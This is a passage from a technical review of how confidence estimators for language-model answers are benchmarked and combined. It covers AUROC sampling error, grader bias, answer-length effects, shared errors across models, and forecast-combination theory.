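Two benchmarks can rank the same estimators differently by accident, because each covers a limited number of questions and most rely on an automated grader that sometimes marks a right answer wrong or a wrong answer right. Rankings can also differ because an estimator really does work better on some kinds of questions than on others. For example, an estimator that detects missing knowledge may fail to detect that a question is ambiguous. Only real differences give a user a reason to switch estimators, so it helps to know how large the accidental ones can be.

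### Sampling error

A benchmark estimates AUROC from a few hundred questions, and another few hundred of the same kind would produce a somewhat different value. Hanley and McNeil published a widely used formula for this error in 1982. For an AUROC of A, with n correct and m incorrect answers, the standard error is

SE = √{[A(1 − A) + (n − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (m − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (n·m)}

Q₁ is the probability that two randomly chosen correct answers both score higher than one incorrect answer, and Q₂ is the probability that one correct answer scores higher than two incorrect ones. Hanley and McNeil approximate them as Q₁ = A/(2 − A) and Q₂ = 2A²/(1 + A).

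Suppose the AUROC is 0.80 and the benchmark has 250 correct and 250 incorrect answers. Then Q₁ is 0.667, Q₂ is 0.711, and the numerator is 0.16 + 6.64 + 17.71 = 24.51. Dividing by 62,500 and taking the square root gives a standard error of 0.020. In about 95% of samples of this size, the estimated AUROC would be within 0.04 of the true value.

Comparing two estimators on the same answers is more precise than comparing them on different answers, because an unusually hard set of questions tends to lower both results. If the two AUROC estimates have the same standard error (SE) and a correlation of r, the standard error of their difference is SE·√(2(1 − r)). With an SE of about 0.02 and r = 0.7, that is 0.015. A gap of 0.02 is then only 1.3 standard errors, and two equally good estimators would differ by at least that much about one time in five. With r = 0.9, the standard error of the difference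 drops to 0.009, and the same gap is fairly strong evidence of a real difference. The correlation is probably higher for two scores computed from the same five samples than for a consistency score and the model's stated confidence.

The comparison is harder when the model is accurate. If a model gets only 25 of 500 questions wrong, the formula gives a standard error of 0.035 if correct answers are the positive class and 0.054 if incorrect answers are. The two values differ because the groups are unequal in size and the approximations for Q₁ and Q₂ assume a particular shape for the two score distributions. With r = 0.7 again, the standard error of the difference is between 0.027 and 0.042, so a gap of 0.05 may be due to chance. The 475 correct answers barely reduce the error, since each is compared with the same 25 wrong ones. Wang and Zhang's results for GPT-5-mini on CoQA, with roughly 28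 wrong answers, are close to this case.

The same formula shows how many labelled answers a user needs. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap at the usual 5% significance level, the standard error of the difference must be no more than the gap divided by 2.8. For an AUROC near 0.80 and a correlation of 0.7, this requires:

| True gap in AUROC | Labels needed if half the answers are wrong | Labels needed if 5% are wrong |
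|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | about 370 | 1,100 to 2,700 |
| 0.02 | about 2,300 | 7,200 to 17,000 |
| 0.01 | about 9,200 | 29,000 to 68,000 |

Averages over several settings are more precise. Over 12 independent settings of 500 balanced answers each, the error of the difference would drop from 0.015 to 0.004. Wang and Zhang's 12 open-ended settings are not fully independent, because four models answered the same questions, but an average gap of 0.02 in their benchmark is still reasonably reliable. The gap of 0.001 between SelfCheckGPT and the degree matrix is too small to rank the two methods reliably.

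### Why the top scorer looks too good

The highest score in a large comparison is usually an overestimate. If 11 estimators all have a true AUROC of 0.80 and are tested on the same 500 balanced answers, each score has a standard error of 0.020. If their errors have a correlation of 0.7, the shared part of the error moves all the scores together, and the rest has a standard deviation of 0.020 × √0.3 = 0.011. The highest of 11 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.59 standard deviations above the mean, so the top score is about 0.017 too high. With 24 estimators, the overestimate is 0.021. On new questions, the top estimator would score 0.80 on average.

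Sampling error can also exaggerate the benefit of choosing an estimator for each setting. Among Wang and Zhang's 11 sampling-based estimators, picking the best one in each of the 12 settings after seeing the results beat the best fixed estimator by 0.018 AUROC. If all 11 were equally good everywhere, the winners in each setting would still gain about 0.017 on average from luck, and the best fixed estimator would gain about 0.005. Choosing per setting would therefore appear 0.012 better even though it had no real benefit. With correlations of 0.9 between estimators, this apparent advantage would be 0.007. The 11 estimators do differ in quality, which leaves less room for luck, but a sizable part of the 0.018 may still be sampling error. A user can avoid the overestimate by choosing the estimator on one set of labelled answers and measuring its AUROC on another.

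### Errors by automated graders

These calculations assume that every label is right. *A Tale of Two Error Categories* (Ilia and Aziz, 2026) reviews 67 papers on uncertainty in generated text, published from 2020 to March 2026. Of these, 61 used an automated grader to decide which answers were correct, and only 14 of those 61 checked the grader against human judgments. The most common grader was a language model (26 papers), followed by word overlap with a reference answer (19 papers). Multiple-choice benchmarks largely avoid grading errors because a program can compare the answer letters.

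A grader produces a false positive when it marks a wrong answer correct, and a false negative when it marks a correct answer wrong. A false negative hurts an estimator that gave the answer high confidence and helps one that gave it low confidence. A false positive has the opposite effect.

In the invented example with six answers, two grading errors are enough to reverse the order of the estimators. Answers 1 to 3 are correct. Estimator A has an AUROC of 1 and estimator B has an AUROC of 0.67, partly because B gives answer 3 a score of 0.34 and answer 4 a score of 0.66. If the grader marks answer 3 wrong and answer 4 correct, its errors match B's, so B's AUROC rises to 1 and A's drops to 0.89.

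Grading errors that are unrelated to the confidence scores don't reorder estimators, apart from chance. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, prove that such errors pull every AUROC toward 0.5. Their equation simplifies to

measured AUROC − 0.5 = (true AUROC − 0.5) · (a + b − 1)

where a is the share of answers marked correct that really are correct, and b is the share marked incorrect that really are incorrect. The factor is the same for all estimators, so the expected order stays the same as long as a + b is greater than 1. Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*, derive a simpler version for a grader that flips each label with probability p: the measured value is A(1 − 2p) + p. The two formulas agree when half the answers are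 correct. A flip rate of 10% turns an AUROC of 0.80 into 0.74.

The loss is much larger for accurate models. If 25 of 500 answers are wrong, a grader that errs on 5% of all answers correctly marks about 24 of them wrong, but also marks about 24 correct answers wrong. Only half of the answers it marks wrong are actually wrong, so b is 0.5, and an AUROC of 0.80 shrinks to about 0.65. A true gap of 0.02 shrinks to 0.01, and detecting it takes roughly four times as many labels.

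Ilia and Aziz measured how automated graders change the AUROC of seven estimators, using four models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters and three sets of questions. For each of the 12 pairs of model and question set, a person labelled 100 answers, and they compared the AUROC under these labels with the AUROC under various automated graders. They grouped the graders by F1, which measures agreement with the human labels and is 1 for a perfect grader. The table shows their published changes in AUROC, averaged over the 12 pairs.

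| F1 of the grader | Change in AUROC for the truly best estimator | Change for the truly worst estimator |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0.7 | −0.04 | 0.00 |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | −0.09 | +0.04 |
| Below 0.3 | −0.12 | +0.12 |

Random grading errors explain part of this pattern, since they reduce an AUROC of 0.80 far more than one of 0.55. But they can't raise the worst estimators' AUROCs further above 0.5, so the poor graders' errors must be correlated with the confidence scores. The most extreme case is TriviaQA with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. Predictive entropy, which measures the spread of the sampled answers without grouping them by meaning, is the worst of the seven estimators under human labels, with an AUROC of 0.67. Under poor graders it averages 0.96 and usually ranks at or near the top.

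A grader can agree well with people and still rank estimators badly. Ilia and Aziz found that graders with F1 values between 0.8 and 0.9 differed considerably in how well they reproduced the human-based ranking. They advise checking a grader's ranking of estimators as well as its individual labels. Their own rankings are uncertain, because an AUROC of 0.80 from 100 answers has a standard error of at least about 0.04. The averages over 12 pairs are more reliable than the ranking within any one pair.

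Language-model graders also differ from one another. Ielanskyi and colleagues found that with a single grader, the standard deviation of an estimator's average AUROC can reach 0.04, twice the sampling error in the balanced example. Using four different graders roughly halves it. They compute an AUROC for each grader and average the results, instead of merging the labels first.

They also showed how much the choice of grader can improve a method's ranking. When they used the average of several language-model graders as the reference, the probability of the least likely token was among the top three estimators on 12.5% of the datasets. When they used the grader most favorable to it, the share rose to 50%. For perplexity, a form of length-normalized token probability, the share rose from 12.5% to 44%. A paper that introduces a new estimator and uses only one grader is therefore weak evidence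 that the estimator is better than existing ones.

### Bias from answer length

Grading errors and confidence scores often correlate because both depend on the length of the answer. For example, ROUGE-L, a common overlap measure, scores an answer by the longest sequence of words it shares with the reference. If the reference is "Thomas Jefferson", the answer "Thomas Jefferson" gets the full score of 1. The answer "The third president of the United States was Thomas Jefferson" gets an F1 of only 0.33, because the two matching words make up a fifth of it. A grader with a cutoff of 0.5 marks this correct answer wrong.

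An estimator that doesn't normalize for length tends to give a long sentence lower confidence. If the benchmark has marked a correct long sentence as wrong, it counts that low confidence as a detected error.

Santilli and colleagues tested eight estimators on four models and four question-answering datasets with seven graders, and found that the ranking of the estimators changed with the grader. Counting the tokens or characters in an answer competed well with real estimators under graders that use word overlap or embeddings, but ranked last under language-model graders. They also collected four human judgments for each of 450 answers. The language-model graders' scores agreed best with these judgments and did not depend on length.

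*Probabilities Are All You Need* (Nguyen, Gupta and Le, 2026) shows that changing only the cutoff for a correct answer can change how methods rank. The authors varied the minimum ROUGE-L score that counts as correct for Gemma-7B on science questions. They compared plain sequence probability with semantic density, which measures how much probability lies on sampled answers close in meaning to the model's main answer. Semantic density has the higher AUROC at a cutoff of 0.1 (0.741 to 0.726), but sequence probability leads at 0.5 (0.823 to 0.750). Answer length may well be the reason, since a stricter cutoff rejects more correct but wordy answers. Their new estimator has the highest AUROC at all five cutoffs, so its lead doesn't depend on the cutoff, at least in this setting.

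Answer length can also carry real information about errors. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) also found that overlap measures overstate how well estimators detect errors, but concluded that answer length can match complex detectors. Ielanskyi and colleagues found length among the top three estimators on 31% of the datasets, even when they averaged over language-model graders. A model may write more when it can't answer correctly. Length is therefore a useful baseline, and an estimator that can't beat it under human or language-model grading isn't worth its extra computation.

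Switching to a language-model grader doesn't remove every shared bias. Santilli and colleagues warn that if the same model grades the answers and helps compute the confidence scores, its grading errors may correlate with those scores. They also suggest that when an answer contains verbalized confidence, its vocabulary or style could affect the grade. They did not test either effect.

### What the model is uncertain about

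Rankings would still differ somewhat with perfect labels and unlimited questions, because models can be uncertain for different reasons. The mix of reasons varies between datasets, but topic and answer format usually vary too. Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026) separated the reasons in *Why Don't You Know?* by writing 539 sets of three related questions with the same kind of short answer.

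Each set has three questions. One has a single correct answer, so the main source of uncertainty is whether the model knows it. Another accepts any of several answers, such as either of the two main factions in the English Civil War. The third is ambiguous because it leaves out necessary information. For example, a clear question about an Indian language spoken in the Jammu region becomes a question about a language spoken in "that region". GPT-5 wrote the questions, and people checked and corrected them.

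Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-14B each answered in one short sentence. Each model's answers were similar in length across the three question types, so length can't explain the differences. GPT-5 graded the answers, and its grades matched a human annotator's in at least 98% of the checked cases for each type.

The researchers measured the prediction rejection ratio (PRR), which is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0 for a random one. To test ambiguity, they mixed ambiguous questions with their clear versions and counted a response to an ambiguous question as correct only if the model asked for clarification or declined to answer. The models did this at most 3.5% of the time, so a good estimator must give low confidence to nearly all the ambiguous questions. The table shows one estimator from each family. Mean token entropy, a token-probability score, measures how widely the model spreads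 its probability over possible next tokens. Verbalized confidence comes from a two-stage prompt.

| Model | Estimator | One valid answer | Several valid answers | Clear and ambiguous questions mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Mean token entropy | 0.568 | 0.541 | 0.491 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Degree matrix (consistency) | 0.639 | 0.595 | 0.550 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Verbalized confidence | 0.427 | 0.201 | 0.372 |
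| Gemma-3-12B | Mean token entropy | 0.587 | 0.499 | 0.377 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Degree matrix (consistency) | 0.486 | 0.420 | 0.341 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Verbalized confidence | 0.437 | 0.338 | 0.460 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Mean token entropy | 0.570 | 0.568 | 0.423 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Degree matrix (consistency) | 0.424 | 0.485 | 0.317 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Verbalized confidence | 0.572 | 0.400 | 0.556 |

With about 539 questions, gaps below roughly 0.06 in the columns for clear questions may be due to chance. The larger gaps show that both the model and the source of uncertainty change the ranking. On Gemma, verbalized confidence is the worst of the three methods for clear questions and the best once ambiguous ones are included, while on Llama it is the worst in every column. P(True) varies even more between models. On questions with one valid answer, its PRR is 0.359 for Qwen but −0.231 for Llama, which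 is worse than random rejection.

**Missing knowledge** is the easiest case for most estimators. A model that never learned a name has to guess, and it usually spreads its probability over several plausible names. Each name then gets a low token probability and repeated samples disagree, so both measures correctly indicate uncertainty. Verbalized confidence works only if the model can detect when it is guessing. On these questions, Qwen's stated confidence is about as good as its token entropy, while Llama's and Gemma's are clearly worse.

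Token probabilities and consistency should be less reliable when a question has **several valid answers**. If a model knows ten equally good answers and gives each a probability of 0.1, two samples agree only a tenth of the time, so both scores are low even though every answer is right. The measured effect is smaller than this argument suggests, which may be because the models return the same answer each time. The degree matrix loses 0.04 on Llama and 0.07 on Gemma, and improves on Qwen. Verbalized confidence loses the most on all three models, although it doesn't depend directly on how probability is divided among the answers. Goloburda and colleagues don't explain why.

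When a question is ambiguous, the model usually picks one interpretation and answers as though the question were clear. If it picks the same interpretation every time, the answer has high token probability and the samples agree, so neither signal reveals the problem. If it switches between interpretations, the samples differ and consistency drops. Verbalized confidence has an advantage because the second prompt repeats the question, giving the model another chance to detect that a phrase like "that region" refers to nothing. On Qwen, adding ambiguous questions lowers the PRR of token entropy by 0.147 and that of verbalized confidence by only 0.016. Goloburda and colleagues report that verbalized confidence generally gets better at this as models get larger, but the effect of size can't be separated from that of training using three models from different families.

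When the researchers combined all three types of question, the number of distinct meanings among the samples had the highest PRR on Gemma and Qwen, at 0.557 and 0.502. These scores call for caution because the count takes only whole numbers, so many answers tie, and PRR can depend on how the program orders tied answers. On Qwen, the count's PRR is 0.094 higher than that of mean token entropy, but its rank correlation with correctness is lower, at 0.326 against 0.375.

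When a model confidently repeats an error, neither consistency scores nor token probabilities detect it, because the model also assigns the false answer a high probability. Its stated confidence will often be high too, since the same learned error affects that estimate. A separate prompt can help only if it leads the model to recall something that conflicts with its answer.

The share of wrong answers that a model repeats in every sample limits how well a consistency score can rank its answers. Suppose all samples agree for every correct answer and for 40% of the wrong ones. The score ranks the other 60% of wrong answers below every correct answer but ties the repeated errors with the correct answers, so its AUROC is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.80. If only 10% of wrong answers are repeated, the AUROC is 0.95. More samples don't help, because the model keeps giving the same answer. A second model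 can expose the error if it hasn't learned the same falsehood.

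## The theory of combining scores

Different estimators fail on different answers. For example, wording affects token probability but not a consistency score that compares meanings. A score that combines both can therefore be better than either one alone. The improvement depends on how closely their errors are correlated and how well the user can weight the two scores.

### The best case

In an invented example, an application scores 100 correct and 100 incorrect answers with two estimators, and each score is either high or low.

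| Consistency | Verbalized confidence | Correct answers | Incorrect answers | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | 50 | 10 | 5.00 |
| High | Low | 25 | 20 | 1.25 |
| Low | High | 15 | 25 | 0.60 |
| Low | Low | 10 | 45 | 0.22 |

The application should start by accepting the answers in the first row, where five are correct for every incorrect one, and then work down the table. In any other order, it would at some point accept more incorrect answers for the same number of correct ones. Ranking the answers by row gives an AUROC of 0.784, compared with 0.725 for consistency alone and 0.650 for verbalized confidence alone.

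The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a result in statistics from 1933, extends this reasoning to any number of scores on any scale. If s is the full list of scores for an answer, the likelihood ratio is

LR(s) = p(s | correct) / p(s | incorrect)

Among all rules that reject the same share of correct answers, the rule that accepts the answers with the highest likelihood ratios accepts the fewest incorrect ones. This holds for every share, so ranking by the likelihood ratio gives the highest possible AUROC. By Bayes' rule, the odds that an answer is correct given all its scores equal the likelihood ratio times the overall odds of a correct answer. The overall odds are the same for every answer, so ranking by the probability of correctness given all the scores produces the same order. No single score can have a higher AUROC, because ranking by one score is one of the possible ways to rank using all of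 them.

Choosing one estimator for a setting is a special case of combining them, in which the others are ignored, so the ideal combination for that setting is at least as good as the oracle choice. This isn't guaranteed for a single formula used in every setting. Answers with the same pair of scores may be correct 90% of the time for one model and 60% for another, so a formula that doesn't take the model into account can do worse than the oracle choice.

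Heng and Soh (2025), in *Know When to Abstain*, applied the lemma to classifiers that can decline to make a prediction. They point out that any order-preserving transformation of the likelihood ratio works as well as the ratio itself, but that the true ratio is unknown in practice. A trained combination can approximate such a transformation, because training a classifier to separate two classes with a suitable loss function approximates an order-preserving function of the likelihood ratio (*Optimal Symmetries in Binary Classification*, 2024). How closely it does so depends on the kind of classifier and the number of labelled answers.

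The guarantee therefore holds only if the user knows the probability of correctness for each list of scores, and if this probability stays the same in operation. If the estimate is poor, or the model or the questions change, a combination can rank answers worse than one of the scores it combines.

### How correlation limits the gain

Even the ideal combination may gain nothing, since a second score that repeats the first adds no information. To see how the gain depends on the overlap, suppose that each score follows a normal distribution with the same spread for correct and incorrect answers. Call the distance between the two averages, in standard deviations, the separation d. Then

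AUROC = Φ(d/√2)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A separation of 1 gives an AUROC of 0.76.

Averaging two such scores leaves the distance between the averages at 1, but some of the random variation cancels out. If the scores have a correlation of ρ among answers of the same kind (all correct or all incorrect), the separation of their average is √(2/(1 + ρ)). For M scores it is √(M/(1 + (M − 1)ρ)). Starting from an AUROC of 0.76 for each score alone, averaging gives:

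| Correlation | Two scores | Five scores | Unlimited number of scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.84 | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| 0.9 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.77 |

At a correlation of 0.5, even an unlimited number of scores does no better than two independent ones. Looking for a score that makes different errors is therefore more useful than adding more scores of the same type. For instance, combining a consistency score with a stated confidence probably helps more than combining it with a second consistency score from the same samples.

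The benefit of combining two scores depends on how correlated they are among correct answers and among incorrect answers, taken separately. Two good scores are always correlated over all answers because both tend to be higher when the answer is correct, but that part of the correlation doesn't reduce the benefit.

Averaging a strong score with a weak one can give a worse result than using the strong score alone. If one score has a separation of 1 and an independent one has a separation of 0.3, their AUROCs are 0.76 and 0.58, and their plain average has an AUROC of 0.74. Weighting them in proportion to their separations, 1 to 0.3, raises it to 0.77. For a plain average to beat a score with an AUROC of 0.76, the second score needs an AUROC of at least 0.62 if the two are independent, 0.70 at a correlation of 0.5, and 0.75 at a correlation of 0.9. Averaging in a highly correlated score therefore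 helps only if it is nearly as good as the first.

Heng and Soh's experiments with image classifiers fit this pattern. They used two types of score. One type comes from the classifier's outputs, and the other measures how close an input lies to earlier examples that the classifier got right or wrong. They measured the average error rate among accepted predictions as the acceptance threshold varies, so lower is better. Averaged over seven datasets with CLIP, a model that matches images to text, the results were:

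| Score | Average error rate of accepted predictions |
|---|---|
| Best output score alone | 5.67% |
| Best distance score alone | 5.89% |
| Two output scores | 5.61% |
| Two distance scores | 6.16% |
| One of each type | 5.01% |

Combining two scores of the same type barely helped or made results worse. On a dataset of product reviews, the best pair of different types lowered the error rate only from 12.2% to 11.9%. Heng and Soh left generative language models to future work, so these figures support the general pattern but don't show how large the gain would be for confidence scores on written answers.

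Heng and Soh also give a theoretical reason for adding scores. If two scores are independent among correct answers and among incorrect answers, their likelihood ratios multiply, so the logarithms add. They state the result for any order-preserving transformation of the ratios, but a sum generally preserves the right order only if each score is on the logarithmic scale. Stretching one score, for example, gives its evidence too much weight in the sum.

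### Why an average of calibrated scores is miscalibrated

A combination can improve the ranking and damage the calibration at the same time. Suppose two estimators each give an answer a confidence of 0.8, both are well calibrated, and half of all answers are correct. The average is 0.8. But if the scores are independent within each kind of answer, they are two separate pieces of evidence, and together they justify more confidence than either one. For scores c₁ and c₂ and an overall accuracy of b, Bayes' rule gives

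odds of a correct answer = [c₁/(1 − c₁)] · [c₂/(1 − c₂)] / [b/(1 − b)]

Here the odds are 4 × 4 / 1 = 16, which is a probability of 0.94.

The result depends heavily on the model's overall accuracy. If the model answers 90% of questions correctly, a score of 0.8 is evidence against the answer. Two such scores give odds of 4 × 4 / 9 = 1.78, or a probability of 0.64. The average is still 0.8, which is now too high.

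This problem extends beyond the example. Ranjan and Gneiting (2010) prove in *Combining probability forecasts* that any weighted average of distinct, calibrated probability forecasts is uncalibrated, unless all the weight is on one of them. The average also lacks sharpness, meaning its probabilities for likely and unlikely events are too close together.

The effect on the usual measures is easy to calculate if each estimator returns only 0.8 or 0.2 and half of the answers are correct. Both scores are 0.8 for 34% of answers, and 94% of those are correct. The scores differ for 32%, and half of those are correct. Both are 0.2 for the remaining 34%, and 6% of those are correct.

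| Score | AUROC | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either estimator alone | 0.80 | 0 | 0.160 |
| Average of the two | 0.90 | 0.096 | 0.131 |
| Bayes' rule | 0.90 | 0 | 0.118 |

The average ranks the answers as well as Bayes' rule does, but its ECE rises from zero to almost 0.1, so a user who selected by ECE alone would reject it.

Multiplying the odds isn't a safe replacement for averaging, because it assumes the scores are independent. If the second estimator always gives the same score as the first, the correct probability is still 0.8, but multiplying the odds gives an overconfident 0.94. For two partly correlated scores, the right value usually lies between 0.8 and 0.94, and the user needs labelled answers to find it.

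Ranjan and Gneiting's solution is to average first and then correct the average with a curve fitted to past outcomes. The curve is the cumulative distribution function of the beta distribution, which has two adjustable parameters. With both set to 3, it turns 0.8 into 0.94, leaves 0.5 unchanged, and turns 0.2 into 0.06, which almost exactly corrects the average in the example. Because the curve always rises, it doesn't change the ranking and so can't fix a bad one. Rabanser (2025), in *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*, also emphasizes this limit of calibration.

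In practice, individual confidence scores are often too high, and averaging them may then improve calibration by accident. The review *Forecast combinations* (2022) notes that averages become underconfident as the individual forecasts diverge, but that the average of similar, overconfident forecasts may remain overconfident. An average of language-model scores can therefore have a low ECE because the scores' overconfidence happens to offset the underconfidence introduced by averaging, and the two may not cancel in another setting.

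### When equal weights beat estimated ones

Economists have worked on the weighting problem for decades. In 1969, Bates and Granger studied how to combine two unbiased forecasts of the same quantity. If the forecasts have error variances σ₁² and σ₂² and their errors have a correlation of ρ, giving the first a weight of w and the second a weight of 1 − w results in the variance

V = w²σ₁² + (1 − w)²σ₂² + 2w(1 − w)ρσ₁σ₂

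The weight that makes V smallest is

w* = (σ₂² − ρσ₁σ₂) / (σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂)

The same formula finds the best weights for normally distributed confidence scores. One first rescales each score so that its averages for correct and incorrect answers differ by 1. The weights that minimize the combined score's variance then best separate correct from incorrect answers, which gives the highest AUROC.

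Combining forecasts with weights estimated from past data often gives worse results than taking a plain average, even though the best weights are by definition at least as good as equal weights. Stock and Watson named this the forecast combination puzzle in 2004, according to *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015).

*The forecast combination puzzle* (Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues, 2016) explains this by noting that the formula for V treats the weight as fixed, whereas an estimated weight changes from one sample to the next. If the errors in the estimated weight w are unrelated to the forecasts y₁ and y₂, they add var(w) · var(y₁ − y₂) to the variance of the combination. For two forecasts with a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.5, a plain average has a variance of 0.75. An estimated weight that is right on average but has a standard deviation of 0.2 raises this to 0.79. When forecasters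 estimate the weight from the same data as the forecasts, the combination can also be biased, even if neither forecast is.

To measure the effect, Claeskens and colleagues simulated a million short time series for each of several cases and estimated the weight from 30 observations each time. When the two forecasts were about equally good, the estimated weights increased the error variance by 3% to 4% compared with a plain average. When one forecast was much better, they reduced it by up to about 15%. A simpler formula that ignores the correlation reduced the error variance by up to 14%, and increased it by at most about 1% when the forecasts were equally good.

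Ignoring the correlation helps because the full formula can produce extreme weights. Claeskens and colleagues show that one weight becomes negative when the correlation exceeds the ratio of the smaller standard deviation to the larger. For confidence scores with separations of 1 and 0.3, this happens at any correlation above 0.3. At a correlation of 0.9, the full formula subtracts about 0.8 times the weak score from the strong one, because the two share most of their random variation. In theory this raises the AUROC from 0.76 for the strong score alone to 0.89. But if the correlation in operation turns out to be 0.5, the same weights give only 0.72. *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* also identifies both estimation error and changes in the data as causes of unreliable weights.

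The puzzle matters less for confidence scores than these examples might suggest. With two equally good scores and a correlation of 0.5, changing the weights from 0.5 each to 0.7 and 0.3 lowers the AUROC only from 0.793 to 0.787. Because the exact weights hardly matter near the optimum, estimating them does little harm but also brings little benefit. Even in economics, the differences can be hard to detect. *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2023) argues that standard tests of forecast accuracy can't distinguish estimated weights from equal ones when both combine the same models.

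Weights matter more when the scores differ in quality. In the earlier example with independent scores, the plain average has an AUROC of 0.742, the strong score alone 0.760, and the best-weighted combination 0.770. Dropping the weak score therefore gives about two-thirds of the possible improvement over the plain average, without requiring exact weights. A user with few labels can take a similar approach by testing the estimators, discarding the clearly weak ones and averaging the rest.

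The number of labels and their balance determine whether anything more ambitious is worthwhile. With 250 correct and 250 incorrect answers, the standard error of an estimated separation is about 0.09, small enough to show that a score with a separation of 0.3 deserves some weight. With 475 correct and 25 incorrect answers, it is about 0.2, and the user can hardly tell a weak score from a useless one. Someone with thousands of balanced labels is in a much better position than the forecaster with 30 observations.

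### Shared blind spots

The calculations so far allow for correlated scores, but a single correlation may hide the worst cases. Token probabilities, consistency, and verbalized confidence all come from the same model, so a falsehood the model has learned can raise all three at once. Such errors limit any combination of these scores, just as repeated errors limit a consistency score. If 40% of the errors look exactly like correct answers on every score, the AUROC can't exceed 0.80, however many labels the user has.

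Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured this problem directly. They took a model's main answer and drew 15 more samples. If the answer was wrong and all the samples had the same meaning, they counted it as a self-consistent error. They then tested how well several estimators distinguish such errors from correct answers, and repeated the test with errors that varied between samples. The AUROC values for Llama-3.1-8B on science questions were:

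| Estimator | Errors that vary | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.819 | 0.633 |
| P(True) | 0.763 | 0.625 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.882 | 0.461 |
| Classifier on activations | 0.925 | 0.792 |
| Classifiers on activations of two models | 0.941 | 0.866 |

Semantic entropy fails on these errors almost by definition, since Tan and colleagues selected them for their consistency. Token probability and P(True) also get much worse, which is more informative because neither depends on repeated samples. But the classifier on the model's own activations still reaches 0.792, so even a combination of methods that uses only one model can catch some of the errors that consistency checks miss.

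Larger models don't solve the problem. Tan and colleagues found that errors that vary between samples become much rarer as models in the Qwen and Llama families grow, while the number of self-consistent errors stays about the same or rises slightly. The remaining errors are thus increasingly the kind that is hardest to detect. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) reports results for GPT-4.1, a model from 2025, on graduate-level science questions. When at least 80% of its 50 samples agreed, the majority answer was still wrong 48% of the time.

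An obvious solution is to get evidence from a second model. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. Tan and colleagues therefore fed the first model's answer to a second model, trained another classifier on the second model's activations, and took a weighted average of the two classifiers' scores. The last row of the table shows the result with Qwen2.5-14B as the second model.

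Some of the improvement may come from the second model's quality rather than its independence. When Tan and colleagues scored the answers of Qwen2.5-7B with the help of Qwen2.5-72B, the best weight for the smaller model's own score was zero, so they had in effect replaced that score with a better one. Llama-3.2-3B is a cleaner test because it is the weaker judge. On the self-consistent errors, its classifier had an AUROC of 0.813 and the original model's had 0.825, while the combination reached 0.845. Adding a weaker score that makes different errors helped, as the theory predicts, but only by 0.02.

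Other studies give less reason to expect different models to make independent errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models are both wrong, they often give the same wrong answer, and that more accurate models do this more. In a benchmark on Colombian law, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of the questions right, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. The paper attributes this to correlated errors, but a majority vote also counts weak models as much as strong ones, which can lower accuracy even without correlated errors. Ding also found signs that GPT and Claude models share some of their confident errors, though he calls this check exploratory.

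The figures of 87% and 9.6% seem to conflict mainly because they have different denominators. Suppose model A gets 100 questions wrong, model B gets 30 of the same questions wrong, and they choose the same wrong answer on 26 of those. They agree on 87% of the questions that both got wrong, but B repeats only 26% of A's errors, and its different answers could expose the other 74%. The question format also affects agreement. With four options, two models that guess independently among the three wrong ones agree a third of the time. Such chance agreement is far less likely when models write their own answers.

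*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses a stricter measure than agreement among joint errors. It divides the number of cases in which both models give the same wrong answer by the number in which at least one is wrong. For someone using model B to check model A's answers, the most relevant number is the share of A's errors that B repeats. A user can measure this share on labelled answers from the task, along with how often B disputes A's correct answers.

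## Experiments with fixed formulas that combine scores

Without labelled answers, a user can't estimate weights and has to set the formula for combining scores in advance. If the scores are about equally good, the exact weights hardly matter. The choice between adding and multiplying the scores matters more, especially when they conflict. Researchers have tried both in four methods: BSDetector, CoCoA, SteerConf and DiNCo.

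### Adding or multiplying two signals

BSDetector, which Chen and Mueller published in 2024, is a weighted sum of a consistency score and self-reflection, the model's verdict on its own answer (1 for correct, 0 for incorrect, 0.5 for uncertain). Wang and Zhang give the formula as

C = 0.7 · consistency + 0.3 · self-reflection

In the example about the third US president, "Jefferson" appears in two of the five samples, so its consistency is 0.4. If the model then rates the answer correct, the confidence is 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.58. If it rates the answer incorrect, the confidence is 0.28. Self-reflection can change the confidence by at most 0.3. This limits the harm when a model rates all its own answers correct, but an error that appears in every sample still gets a confidence of at least 0.7, even if the model rates it incorrect.

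CoCoA, which Vashurin and colleagues proposed in 2025 in a separate paper from their benchmark, multiplies a token-probability score by a consistency score. Hobelsberger, Winner and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods in Large Language Models*, calculate it as a product of two uncertainties:

U = −log P(y) · (1/M) · Σ [1 − s(y, yᵢ)]

P(y) is the probability of the answer's full token sequence, and s is the probability, according to an entailment model, that the answer and sample yᵢ agree. If "Jefferson" has a probability of 0.6, the first factor is 0.51. If two of five samples match it, the second factor is 0.6, and the uncertainty is 0.31. If all five samples match, the uncertainty is zero however low P(y) is.

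*When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?* (Chauhan, Gyanchandani and Bouchard, 2026) uses the same name for the product of two confidences, the length-normalized token probability and the answer's average similarity to the samples. One low factor is enough to make this score low.

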